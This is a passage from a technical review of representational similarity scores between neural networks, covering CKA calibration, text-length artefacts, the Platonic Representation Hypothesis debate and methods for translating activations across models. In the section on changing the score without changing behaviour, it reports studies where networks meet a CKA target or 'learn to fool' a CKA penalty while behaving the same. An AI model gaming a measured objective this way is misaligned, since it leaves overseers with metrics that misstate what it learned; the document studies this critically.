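1. Compute the score for the correctly paired tables.
2. Shuffle the rows of one table, so that each text is paired with a random other text, and compute the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times.
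3. Put the real score and the shuffled scores in one list and sort it. For a 5% error rate and 200 shuffles, the threshold τ is the 191st of the 201 values, counting from the lowest.
4. Report (score − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if the score is below τ. A perfect score of 1 stays at 1.

They also report a p-value. To calculate it, they add 1 to the number of shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real score, then divide by the number of shuffles plus 1.

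For the two models that share half their variance, raw CKA is 0.85 and the threshold would be close to 0.80. The calibrated score is therefore 0.05/0.20 = 0.25, which is the true value. This is why calibrated and debiased CKA agree closely in Gröger and colleagues' tests.

When a study reports the best layer pair, each shuffle has to repeat the search for that pair. It applies one new order of texts to all the layers of model B, recomputes the score for every layer pair and records the maximum. These maxima then determine the threshold. Using the same order for every layer preserves the resemblance between neighbouring layers, and therefore the effective number of comparisons. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then picking the best does not work, because choosing the maximum inflates the result again.

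All this takes little compute for most scores. Shuffling the texts doesn't change the dot products within each model, so a computer only has to reorder them. On an old consumer graphics card, 200 shuffles for linear CKA added 20 milliseconds per layer pair.

The main synthetic test used pairs of unrelated random tables with 128 to 4,096 rows and 128 to 2,048 columns. Some tables had normally distributed entries, and others had distributions with more extreme values. For most measures, raw scores rose with the ratio of columns to rows (d/n), while calibrated scores stayed at zero. False alarms occurred in at most 5% of cases, as intended. When the researchers added a shared signal, the detection rate rose quickly with the signal's strength. When they added enough noise to hide a fixed signal completely, raw scores were still 0.4 to 0.6. To test the depth problem, they built pairs of random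 "models" with 2 to 128 layers each, in which every layer had eight times as many dimensions as there were texts. The maximum raw score rose with the number of layers, but the maximum calibrated score did not.

But this test is easy to pass. In Gröger and colleagues' comparison of language and image models, all 204 pairs scored above chance at the 5% level, so the size of the calibrated score is more informative than its significance. Calibration removed most of the apparent rise in CKA with model capability, but not the rise in neighbour overlap. Comparison with untrained networks is a stricter test than shuffling the texts. The guarantee about false alarms also holds only if the texts are interchangeable. If a test set contains ten paraphrases of each question, the researcher should shuffle whole groups of paraphrases or shuffle within groups, depending on which similarity is being tested.

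### Text length

Shuffling cannot correct for similarity that comes from properties of the texts unrelated to the researcher's question. If two models' representations are similar only because both encode text length, shuffling destroys that similarity along with any other, so text length still raises the calibrated score.

Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, explain how length gets into a representation. Within one layer of a language model, hidden states tend to point in broadly the same direction. We can treat each token's hidden state as a shared vector μ plus noise that differs from token to token. Averaging over a text keeps μ and shrinks the noise, and the more tokens there are, the more it shrinks. Two long texts therefore both end up near μ, whatever they are about. For texts of a and b tokens, the expected cosine similarity is roughly

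1/√((1 + r/a)(1 + r/b))

where r is the noise's average squared length divided by that of μ. Mitra and Kumar's synthetic test used random vectors with 4096 entries and an r of about 41. At that value, the formula gives a cosine of 0.20 for two unrelated texts of 10 tokens, 0.71 for two of 100 tokens and 0.96 for two of 1,000.

The formula describes texts within one model, but it also matters for comparisons between models. It implies that, in any model, every text's nearest neighbours are the longest texts in the set. Two otherwise unrelated models would then share far more neighbours than the chance level of k/(n − 1), which assumes that the two tables are independent, because both tables depend on the same text lengths. Length can therefore inflate neighbour overlap, even though the measure is highly resistant to width. Debiased CKA would stay near zero in this simple case, because the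 noise in one model is unrelated to the noise in the other. A real model might also encode length as a direction of its own, which would raise CKA as well.

In their main experiment, Mitra and Kumar tested whether models for writing code represent other programming languages in a Python-like way. They gave CodeLlama-7B the solutions to 164 programming problems, with each problem solved in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. For each problem, they measured how much closer Python was to the other languages than those languages were to one another. Then they checked whether this "Python proximity" depended on the ratio of the shortest solution's length to the longest's.

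When proximity was measured by the cosine similarity of averaged hidden states, Python looked closest on problems where the solutions were of similar length. The length ratio explained 72% of the variation in Python proximity, with a standardised coefficient of +0.86. Across four code models, length alone explained 52% to 75% of the variation by cosine. With CKA, the effect reversed direction, with a coefficient of −0.37, and length and two other predictors together explained only 13% of the variation.

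This is good evidence that cosine similarity mixes differences in length with differences in content, but some of the paper's other conclusions are weaker. Mitra and Kumar argue that Python seems central because its solutions use fewer tokens. But in their own formula, shorter texts have lower cosine similarity, so brevity should make Python look more distant. They also treat high CKA values as proof that real convergence between languages remains after controlling for length. For English and French sentences in Mistral-7B, CKA averaged 0.9997. But they computed CKA separately for each pair of sentences, using only the tokens that both sentences contained, with a minimum of three. With three rows and 4096 evenly varying columns, the chance level is 4096/4099, or 0.9993, so a score of 0.9997 could be almost entirely an artefact of width.

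Averaging over tokens is sometimes justified. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, gave the language model Qwen3-14B 1,024 image captions from Wikipedia and asked it to imagine each scene. They then compared its hidden states with an image model's representations of the actual pictures. Averaging over the tokens that Qwen generated gave a debiased CKA of 0.41, higher than any single token. Averaging over the prompt tokens gave 0.18, no better than the best single prompt tokens. They also warn that averaging can affect the alignment between unrelated sets of representations, which they checked by shuffling the captions and pictures.

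The choice of inputs can change the result even when length is not a factor. Klabunde and colleagues studied distortion-resistant classifiers on ImageNet, then repeated the study with models trained on two smaller datasets. In the repeat, CKA and Procrustes no longer showed a significant link between resistance to distortion and similarity.

### Changing the score without changing the behaviour

A few unusual texts can also make a similarity score misleading. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) copy a table and move one row of the copy further and further away, leaving the other rows identical. CKA falls towards roughly √γ/n, where γ is the effective dimension and n is the number of texts. With 1,000 texts and an effective dimension of 100, that is 0.01. Conversely, if both models place the same text extremely far from the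 rest, that text alone pushes CKA towards 1. The oversized first-token vectors of language models are outliers of this kind.

Davari and colleagues prove more generally that moving any subset of the rows a long way in one direction lowers CKA. The move may not change the model's output, because it has no effect on the next layer if that layer's weights are perpendicular to that direction. They also show that moving one class of inputs away from another can lower CKA without affecting a linear classifier that separates the two, or its margin.

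Training can produce the same outcome as these deliberate edits. According to the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, Davari and colleagues modified the representations in several layers of a network until the CKA values between them matched a pattern chosen in advance, and the network's behaviour hardly changed. A network could therefore meet a CKA target or pass mark with little change in its behaviour.

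In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) used CKA as a training target. Yunis wanted several small language models to learn different things, so that their combined predictions would be more accurate on unfamiliar text. Each new model was penalised during training if its representations had a high CKA with those of an earlier model. The penalty lowered CKA, but the models' gradients, which show how each model's internal vectors would have to change to improve its next-token predictions, remained as similar as in models trained without it. On text from Simple English Wikipedia, the combined models' prediction error was 7.69 with the penalty and 7.68 without it. Yunis concludes that the models had "learned to fool the CKA objective" while their output behaviour stayed very similar.

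The evidence for that last point is indirect, because equal errors and similar gradients do not prove that the models make the same predictions. The penalty formula Yunis gives is also the uncorrected one, applied to batches of only 64 texts, each represented by nearly 200,000 numbers. With so few texts and so many numbers, even unrelated representations have a CKA close to 1 if their variance is evenly spread. A model could therefore lower its score by concentrating its variance in fewer directions, without becoming less similar to its predecessors. Yunis tried averaging over tokens and projecting the vectors into fewer dimensions, but neither improved the combined predictions.

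In image classification, the same penalty did make the gradients less similar, and a simple classifier trained on the combined representations reached 35.7% accuracy on a new set of 100 categories, up from 29.8%. Low CKA can therefore accompany a real difference in what models have learned, but it does not guarantee one.

### Checklist for a reported score

1. Find the width d and the number of texts n. For uncorrected CKA, d/(n + d) is a rough upper estimate of the chance level for two models of equal width.
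2. Look for a debiased score or a shuffled baseline. If there is neither, a rise in CKA with model size may just reflect width.
3. If the study reports the best layer or the best pair of layers, check that the shuffled baseline repeats the search.
4. Check whether the texts differ in length, language or format. A result that disappears among texts of equal length was probably about length.
5. Ask how the researchers chose one vector per text, and whether removing a few extreme texts or tokens changes the score.
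6. Compare at least two kinds of score, such as debiased CKA and neighbour overlap, because their weaknesses differ.
7. For any claim about behaviour, look for a direct test of behaviour.

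## Do separately trained language models converge on the same geometry?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim based on similarity scores. It proposes that neural networks trained on different data and for different tasks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name refers to Plato's view that the things we see are imperfect copies of ideal forms. Similarly, a photograph of a dog and a sentence about that dog are two partial records of one event, and a good enough model of either photographs or sentences would have to capture the reality behind both.

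The "statistical model" has a fairly definite meaning. As *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) recounts, the dot product of two events' vectors in the ideal representation equals their pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log[P(a, b)/(P(a) × P(b))]

If a and b each occur in 1% of observations and occur together in 0.5%, they occur together 50 times as often as they would by chance, and their PMI is log 50, or about 3.9. Events that tend to occur together therefore get similar vectors. The same paper rejects the hypothesis, partly because the distribution of events in the world is not itself a representation, so representations can't converge to it. This is a fair objection to the wording, but it leaves open whether models are approaching some common geometry, which the experiments test.

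Huh and colleagues suggested three reasons why models might converge. First, fewer representations work well for many tasks than for only a few, so broadly trained models have less room to differ. Second, larger models are better at finding a good representation, if one exists. Third, networks tend to settle on simple solutions, and this tendency is stronger in larger networks. All three imply that more capable models should have more similar representations.

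To test this, Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to vision models and the matching captions to language models. For each pair of models, they computed neighbour overlap with k = 10 for every combination of layers and kept the best score. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with the vision models, but the overlap was small. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement with the language model OpenLLaMA-3B and the vision model DINOv2 and got 0.135, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten, against 0.01 by chance. They add that Huh and colleagues had seen only a weak trend with CKA. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), which explains alignment by linear features, also notes that the trend appeared only with neighbour overlap. The original claim was about a whole model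 of reality, so it went well beyond this evidence about ten nearest neighbours.

### The trend after calibration

Gröger and colleagues reran the experiment with 17 vision models and 12 language models, making 204 pairs, again on 1,024 images and captions. Before calibration, CKA rose with the language model's capability, with a correlation of 0.86. But the models' widths ranged from about a fifth of the number of inputs to eight times that number, so the width artefact could have been large. After calibration by shuffling, the correlation fell to 0.45 for CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap.

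Gröger and colleagues also checked whether models agree on the distances between neighbouring inputs. A version of CKA that is sensitive only to small distances showed no alignment after calibration. They therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, under which capable models converge on which inputs are close to each other but not on the distances between them. This claim is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis and compatible with it.

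Their argument is strongest as an explanation of why the older CKA results looked so good, and weaker as evidence that global convergence is absent. A correlation of 0.45 is still positive, and a later reply showed that the drop depends on what exactly they calibrated.

### How close is a neighbour?

Koepke and colleagues challenged the remaining evidence. With 1,024 inputs, the ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1%. Two models may pick the same neighbour from such a sparse set because nothing better is available. Among a million images, a vision model given a photograph of a car can find another car in the same pose, while a language model working from the captions finds the same make of car in any pose, so the two models' choices no longer match even though both are sensible.

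They kept the original 1,024 queries and enlarged the pool of possible neighbours to 15 million images with captions. At k = 10, overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Overlap between models that process the same kind of data stayed much higher, at 0.35 to 0.62 in the enlarged pools. When k grew with the pool so that it always covered the nearest 1%, overlap between vision and language models stayed stable. In a pool of a million, the link between overlap and capability disappeared at k = 10 but returned when k covered the nearest 1%. On this reading, what Gröger and colleagues called local agreement was agreement about broad categories.

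The trend of more capable language models overlapping more with vision models has also flattened. Koepke and colleagues tested whether the old trend line predicted the overlap with DINOv2 for 55 language models, including recent ones stronger than any in the original study. When they measured capability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line's predictions were less accurate than using the recent models' average overlap for every model. With two measures closer to text prediction, the line kept some predictive value (R² of 0.30 and 0.49). The vision models stayed fixed, so they might be limiting further growth, though the flattening also appeared with the largest version of DINOv2.

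### Links without lengths

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) raised a different objection to Gröger and colleagues. CKA differs from neighbour overlap in two ways, since it is global rather than local and it takes distances into account. If the trend in one measure survives calibration and the trend in the other doesn't, either difference could be responsible.

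You et al. therefore built a measure that is global but ignores distances. A minimum spanning tree connects all n inputs using n − 1 links with the smallest possible total length. The new score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. After calibration, it generally rose with capability, much as neighbour overlap did. They concluded that models converge on relations between inputs at both local and global scales, but not on distances.

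To test distances, they gave each shared link a weight that shrinks as its two lengths diverge:

weight = exp(−|log(length in A) − log(length in B)|/τ)

Here each model's lengths are first divided by a typical large distance in that model. Lowering τ weakened the agreement between models and made it rise less with capability. But the test quickly becomes very strict as τ falls. At τ = 1, a link whose lengths differ by 10% keeps 91% of its weight. At τ = 0.01, the middle setting, it keeps less than 0.01%, and even a 1% difference removes almost two thirds of the weight. No one expects separately trained models to agree that closely, so the flat trends at strict settings are weak evidence about whether distances are slowly becoming more alike.

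### The October 2026 reply

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi and colleagues argue that these studies disagree mainly because their tests differ in strictness. The strictest test requires models to agree on all distances, while weaker tests require agreement only on neighbours or on spanning trees. A pair of models can therefore pass one study's test and fail another's. The Platonic claim is about the strictest kind of agreement, but the original evidence for it came from one of the weaker tests.

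They point out that a spanning tree always includes each input's link to its nearest neighbour. In their vision–language pairs, these links made up about 88% of those shared by the two models' trees, so the tree score mostly repeats neighbour overlap with k = 1. The remaining links, which join separate clusters, matched more often than chance in at least 93% of pairs, but whether that agreement grows with model size remained unresolved.

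They reply that adding inputs while keeping k fixed makes the test stricter, so overlap should fall somewhat on larger pools. When they measured it on sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs, median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The stricter test explains this drop, but vision and language models with the same geometry would still pass it.

Their most consequential argument concerns calibration. Gröger and colleagues calibrated the highest CKA over all pairs of layers. Shi and colleagues found that the threshold then follows whichever layer pair has the highest chance level. That need not be the pair with the highest real score. Some invented numbers show how this can turn a rise into a fall:

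| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Highest CKA of any layer pair | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Chance level of that same pair | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Highest chance level of any pair | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Score calibrated by the pair's own chance level | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Score calibrated by the highest chance level | 0.22 | 0.15 |

The procedure still limits false alarms, but it is less suitable for comparing the amount of similarity across model sizes. In real model families, the rank correlation between CKA and the size of the language model changed as follows:

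| Language model family | Before calibration | After calibrating the best-layer score |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Debiased CKA has a chance level of zero in every layer, and calibration changed its trends by at most 0.06. At a fixed layer, either halfway through the model or at the end, calibrated CKA kept the sign of its trend in all four families. Shi and colleagues conclude that global convergence remains an open question, and that seems right. This result, however, only removes evidence against convergence. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA rows include only three model sizes each, too few for any trend to be significant.

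They also found that, in the BLOOMZ family, whether larger models look more or less like vision models depends on how the researcher treats a few extreme activation values. The original study clipped these values before comparing models, which gave mid-depth trends of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. With plain normalisation to unit length instead, the trends were −1.00 and −0.92.

### Language models compared with one another

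Nearly all the evidence so far comes from comparing a vision model with a language model. These comparisons suit the original hypothesis, but they are a poor guide to how closely two language models agree. Language models take the same kind of input, learn from overlapping text and usually share the transformer design, so one would expect them to agree more with each other than with a vision model.

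Koepke and colleagues had a model write detailed captions for photographs in 1,000 categories, then compared how language models rank the distances between captions within a category. Six models from different families agreed closely, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Shi and colleagues found that copies of Pythia-410M trained from different random starts kept nearly the same neighbour overlap as the evaluation set grew, while overlap between vision and language models fell steeply. The Pythia copies shared their architecture and training data, so agreement was most likely between them.

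Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, found much less agreement in a more varied group of 16 models, which included older encoder models and GPT-2 as well as recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. The RSA score, a rank correlation of distances, was about 0.53 on ordinary web text. They then kept only pairs of texts in which one was among the other's nearest neighbours in at least one of the two models. The correlation was about 0.31 when neighbours were the nearest 20% of texts, and about 0.10 when they were the nearest 0.5%.

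Part of that drop comes from how the text pairs were selected. Texts that are very close in one model will often be less close in the other, which lowers the correlation even if the models are equally noisy at all distances. A second version of the test, which gives pairs smoothly less weight as distance increases, should suffer less from this problem, and it gave the same pattern. The finding is also compatible with the calibrated vision–language results, because Wu and Khosla compare broad and fine agreement within a pair of models, while Gröger and colleagues ask which kind of agreement grows with capability.

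Wu and Khosla tested what the models' geometries have in common by comparing one model's distances among original sentences with another model's distances from the originals to altered versions. Adding or removing negation, as in changing "nobody is riding the bicycle" to "a person is riding the bicycle", cut the correlation from 0.43 to 0.18. Reversing who advised whom in a sentence about a president and a doctor hardly changed it. In a separate test, both models were given lists of made-up words, and their rankings still correlated at 0.31. Some of the shared geometry must therefore come from features like spelling and length rather than meaning. Length is an especially plausible source because the representations were averages over tokens.

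The lowest figures come from a small study posted on an online forum, which used debiased CKA on 10,000 texts to compare six models of 1 to 3 billion parameters at nine depths each. For four pairs from different families, the best score was between 0.18 and 0.22 and the average between 0.05 and 0.11. Two sizes of Llama 3.2 reached 0.91 at best and 0.61 on average. None of 500 shuffles matched the real cross-family scores, so the similarity between families is real but weak by this measure. The researcher also fitted a linear map between models on general text and used it to transfer a classifier for sports news. Accuracy was 97% between the two Llama models but 71% between Gemma and Qwen, where guessing would give 50%. With one researcher and five pairs, the study is suggestive at most, but it guards against the width problem better than some larger studies.

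### Untrained networks agree more

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared trained models with untrained ones, a control that most studies omit. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions to 14 models from eight families. CKA averaged 0.612 over all 91 pairs of trained models, and 0.864 for the same architectures with random weights. They conclude that training drives models apart, and that much of the apparent convergence comes from architecture.

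The untrained figure of 0.864 comes from CKA without debiasing, so it could be an artefact of the models' widths, which range from 1,536 to 5,120. With 800 texts and variance spread evenly over all directions, unrelated tables of these widths would have an average CKA of about 0.78. Width could therefore account for most of the figure, though real hidden states are less evenly spread.

But neighbour overlap, which width does not inflate, is also higher for untrained networks (0.592 with k = 5) than for trained ones (0.435). Chance is 0.006, and overlap would be about 0.025 if the networks distinguished only which of the four problem sets a text came from, so the untrained networks do agree on which problems are close together.

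Untrained transformers probably score higher than trained ones because their attention is spread almost evenly. The last token's hidden state is then roughly a fixed vector plus a random mixture of the words before it, so texts that share many words end up close together in any untrained transformer. If so, training could replace this shared geometry based on word overlap with a different one that is also partly shared, and the higher untrained score doesn't show that training only removes common structure. Comparing each trained model with its own untrained version would help to separate these possibilities. The result does show that untrained networks can easily score higher than shuffled data.

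Usama and Chang also found that the models' representations were more similar on problems that most of the models got wrong. CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. Neighbour overlap was also higher on the harder problems, at 0.645 against 0.584. The two groups were similar in size (201 and 224 problems), so the chance levels should be similar. Attention was more diffuse on hard problems, which Usama and Chang think makes models more alike. That fits the account of untrained networks above, because a model that fails to pick out the relevant words computes something like an average of all of them.

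In mathematics the pattern reversed, with a similarity of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work alike. However, the groups within a single subject are small, and chance CKA is higher in smaller groups. With an effective dimension of 100, it is 0.77 for 30 problems and 0.50 for 100 problems.

Agreement was also higher in earlier layers. CKA averaged 0.875 in the layers before the point where a probe could first predict whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after it. These models are therefore more alike in how they encode a problem than in how they produce an answer.

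### What "converge" can mean

In its weakest sense, convergence means that the representations of separately trained models are more similar than expected by chance. This is well established between language models from different families, and even between vision and language models, but it is also true of untrained networks.

In a stronger sense, convergence means that training makes models more alike than their architectures already make them. The only direct comparison here, by Usama and Chang, suggests the opposite. It covers one set of problems and uses two scores, neither of which can show whether the structure that trained models share arose during training.

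The Platonic hypothesis says that models' representations become more similar as the models become more capable. Between vision and language models, this holds for the nearest 1% of neighbours in the original study's models, prepared as they were in that study. Recent models no longer follow that trend on reasoning tests, and it is undecided whether the trend holds for global geometry. Comparisons between language models measure how similar they are now, not whether the similarity is growing, so the hypothesis is largely untested for them.

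Convergence could also mean arriving at the same fine geometry. Vision and language models have not converged in this sense. Language models match each other much more closely, but correlations range from 0.10 on the nearest web texts to 0.98 on captions within a category. The results probably depend as much on the choice of models and texts as on any general law.

Landau and Keren distinguish a modest reading of the hypothesis, that models come to share a statistical model of their data, from a strong one, that they recover the structure of the world. Similarity scores can't support the strong reading. If an internal state responds to dogs and also to horses in poor light, finding the same state in a second model doesn't show whether it represents dogs or both dogs and dimly lit horses. Two models trained on much the same text may also share its errors.

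## How can one model's activations be translated into another's?

Researchers translate model A's hidden states into estimates of model B's by fitting a map on most of the paired texts and testing it on the rest. The main choice is how flexible to make the map. A tightly constrained map needs few texts but can capture only some kinds of difference between the models. A more flexible map can capture more, but it can also learn patterns specific to the texts used to fit it.

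Below, X and Y are again the two models' centred tables.

### Rotations

The Procrustes map is the rotation or reflection Q that gives the Procrustes distance, so it minimises ‖XQ − Y‖. Schönemann published the exact solution in 1966. It uses the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and a second rotation:

XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, and then Q = UVᵀ

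The solution keeps the two rotations and drops the stretch, Σ.

Suppose model A places text 1 at (2, 0) and text 2 at (0, 1), while model B places them at (1.2, 1.6) and (−0.8, 0.6). We skip centring to keep the arithmetic short.

1. Multiplying the tables gives an XᵀY with rows (2.4, 3.2) and (−0.8, 0.6).
2. These rows are perpendicular, with lengths 4 and 1. So U is the identity matrix, Σ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, and Vᵀ has rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6).
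3. Q = UVᵀ therefore has the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), which is a rotation of about 53 degrees.
4. Model A places a third text at (1, 2). Its translation is 1 × (0.6, 0.8) + 2 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (−1, 2).

The map reproduces model B's activations for both fitted texts exactly, and it preserves the length of the third text's activation vector and its angles to the other two. The accuracy of the translation depends on how close the mapped vector is to model B's own activation for the third text.

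Aligning real models requires more than two texts, because n texts determine the rotation in at most n of the d directions. The SVD sets the rotation arbitrarily in the remaining directions. Researchers often reduce each table to its leading principal components first, which also lets them align models of different widths.

Even so, a rotation can work with few pairs. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) fitted one between the word embeddings of a small French-trained model and those of GPT-2, using 194 pairs of French and English words. On 48 held-out pairs, the nearest vector was the correct translation 69% of the time (±9 points). The figure was only 25% for an English model with the same architecture as the French one, which was trained on 71 times as much text but failed to learn English grammar. The paper concludes that alignment tracks grammatical competence, but one failed model is weak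 evidence for that.

### Affine and nonlinear maps

An affine map allows any matrix W plus a constant vector. With thousands of columns, ordinary least squares overfits badly, so researchers usually add a penalty on large weights. This is ridge regression:

minimise ‖XW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖², which gives W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

A larger λ keeps the weights smaller. The constant sends model A's average vector to model B's.

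To see the effect of a linear map's extra freedom, suppose model B had placed text 2 at (−2.4, 1.8), three times as far from the origin. The best rotation would be the same as before and would still send the third text to (−1, 2). A linear map without a penalty would fit both texts exactly and send the third to (0.6, 0.8) + 2 × (−2.4, 1.8) = (−4.2, 4.4). The linear map is right if model B really stretches that direction, but if text 2 is just unusual, the map wrongly applies the same stretch to other texts. We can't tell which is true from the two fitted texts, because a linear map would fit them exactly wherever model B had placed them.

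The same thing happens with full-size models whenever there are no more texts than columns, so only results on held-out texts are informative in those cases. Gabriel and colleagues, for example, fitted maps between models of width 2048, each with about 4.2 million weights, on 128 texts at a time.

The reverse of a rotation is its transpose, but the best affine map from model B to model A is generally not the inverse of the best one from A to B. When the widths differ, no inverse exists. Even with equal widths, regression shrinks whatever it can't fully predict. If two standardised quantities have a correlation of 0.8, the best prediction of either one is 0.8 times the other, so a round trip returns only 0.64 of the original value. This affects how researchers transfer probes and steering vectors between models, because probes need a map in the opposite direction from steering vectors. *Do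 Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) fits the map in each direction separately, on neutral text.

Fitting an affine map takes little enough compute to do for many pairs of models. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used affine maps between the residual streams of small and large models to transfer entire sparse autoencoders.

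A nonlinear map replaces the matrix with a small neural network. It has no closed-form solution, so researchers train it step by step and use a separate set of texts to decide when to stop. It generally needs the most data. If it translates well, that is weaker evidence that the two models are alike, because a flexible enough network could compute something that model A had not computed.

### One space for many models

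Translating between five models in every direction takes 20 maps. A shared space takes only five, one per model. Generalized Procrustes Analysis, which Gower introduced in 1975, builds such a space from rotations. Gabriel and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Centre each model's table and reduce it to the same number D of principal components, giving X₁, X₂ and so on.
2. Use the first model's table as a provisional consensus, G.
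3. For each model m, find the rotation Rₘ that brings Xₘ closest to G, using the SVD as above.
4. Replace G with the average of the rotated tables.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the total misfit, Σₘ‖XₘRₘ − G‖², stops falling.

The alignment starts from the first model, then rotates every model, including the first, towards an average that changes as the models are rotated. A new text is placed in the shared space by subtracting the model's average from the text's hidden state, projecting the result onto the model's D components, and rotating it. Reversing these steps for another model gives an estimate of that model's hidden state, without whatever lay outside the D components.

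All the models must process the same texts, and the number of texts limits D. Gabriel and colleagues found that accuracy stopped improving once D reached 200, because each fit used 128 texts and 128 centred points can vary in at most 127 directions. They had first taken the plateau for a property of the models. They also found that letting held-out texts influence the choice of components had raised accuracy by up to 0.019. Their shared space matched texts across models better than separate linear maps did at the final layer, but worse in the middle layers.

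Anchors provide a shared space without fitting any map. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, choose a set of anchor texts and describe every other text by its cosine similarity to each of them:

r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, aₘ))

With 300 anchors, each text becomes a list of 300 numbers, whatever the model's width. In the worked example, texts 1 and 2 can serve as the anchors. The third text is at (1, 2) in model A and (−1, 2) in model B, but its cosines to the anchors are 0.45 and 0.89 in both models, because rotation doesn't change angles.

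Moschella and colleagues tested anchor-based conversion on two sets of English word embeddings, FastText and Word2Vec, using about 20,000 words found in both. The two original vectors for a word had an average cosine similarity of 0.01. Converting them with 300 random anchors raised the average to 0.86, and a word's closest match in the other set was then usually the word itself. The converted sets shared only roughly five of a word's ten nearest neighbours (a Jaccard similarity of 0.34 to 0.39).

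The anchors need not be identical in both models, but some correspondence between them is necessary, as *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) emphasises. Moschella and colleagues, for example, used Amazon reviews and their counterparts in another language.

The method assumes that the models differ only by a change that preserves angles, which is doubtful for language models. Their hidden states tend to point in broadly the same direction, so a text's cosine similarity to every anchor can be close to 1. In *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026) add that random anchors can be redundant, that cosine similarity discards a vector's length, and that a little noise greatly changes the angle of a vector near the origin.

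They made two changes. Their anchors are learned weighted averages of many texts, which reduces the noise in each anchor. And instead of the cosine they use

s(x, a) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

where μ is the model's average vector and Σ here is the covariance matrix of its hidden states. Dividing by the covariance removes any stretching, so an affine change to the model leaves s the same.

Svendsen and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers on reviews in one language and applied them to reviews in another, with a different BERT model for each language. On French reviews, classifiers trained on the other four languages had F1 scores (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 67 to 69 with the original method, which uses random anchors and cosines, and about 92 with the new method. A classifier trained directly on the French model's vectors scored 94. The researchers also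 matched last-token hidden states between GPT-2, TinyLlama and Gemma on 3,300 sentences generated from templates. The original method was unstable on this task, and the new one did much better.

Removing all stretching can make even unrelated models match perfectly when there are fewer texts than columns, a problem Kornblith and colleagues identified for similarity scores. In practice, Svendsen and colleagues use a weakened version of the formula, which removes stretching only approximately. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (Kim and Han, 2026) instead uses anchor coordinates to transfer directions associated with behaviour from one model family to another.

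### Translation without paired texts

All these methods need at least some texts whose vectors are known in both models. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, showed that text embeddings can be translated without any. A text embedding is a single vector for a whole passage, produced by a model trained to place similar passages close together. Their method, vec2vec, trains small networks that carry embeddings from each model into a shared space and out again. Training combines four goals:

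- **Indistinguishability:** a second set of networks tries to tell translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to defeat it.
- **Reconstruction:** a vector that enters the shared space and returns to its own model should come back unchanged.
- **Cycle consistency:** so should a vector translated to the other model and back.
- **Preserved relations:** the dot products between texts should survive translation.

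The researchers gave vec2vec a million passages from each model, with no passage in both sets. Each translated vector was then closest to the right one among 8,192 candidates in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair of models.

Six of the 20 ordered pairs provide little evidence about the method, however. In pairs among GTE, E5 and Stella, the untranslated vectors already matched correctly at least 99% of the time. All three models were built on BERT and probably inherited its coordinates. The other 14 pairs are much stronger evidence, because the untranslated vectors almost never matched correctly. Optimal transport, a family of methods for matching two sets of points with the least total mismatch, almost never found the right matches either, even though they were among its candidates.

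The accuracy of the translations also depends on the kind of text. Translators trained on web queries and Wikipedia answers remained accurate on tweets for most pairs of models, but their accuracy often fell sharply on medical records. For translation from IBM's Granite to GTE, it fell from 95% to 8%. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result.

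Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced the competing networks with a simpler procedure:

1. Group each model's embeddings into clusters, and pair up the clusters of the two models so that the similarities between clusters agree as closely as possible.
2. Use the paired cluster centres as anchors, and describe every embedding by its cosines to them.
3. Match each embedding from model A with the average of its nearest neighbours from model B in these coordinates.
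4. Fit a Procrustes map to the resulting approximate pairs.
5. Translate, match and fit again, typically 50 to 100 times.

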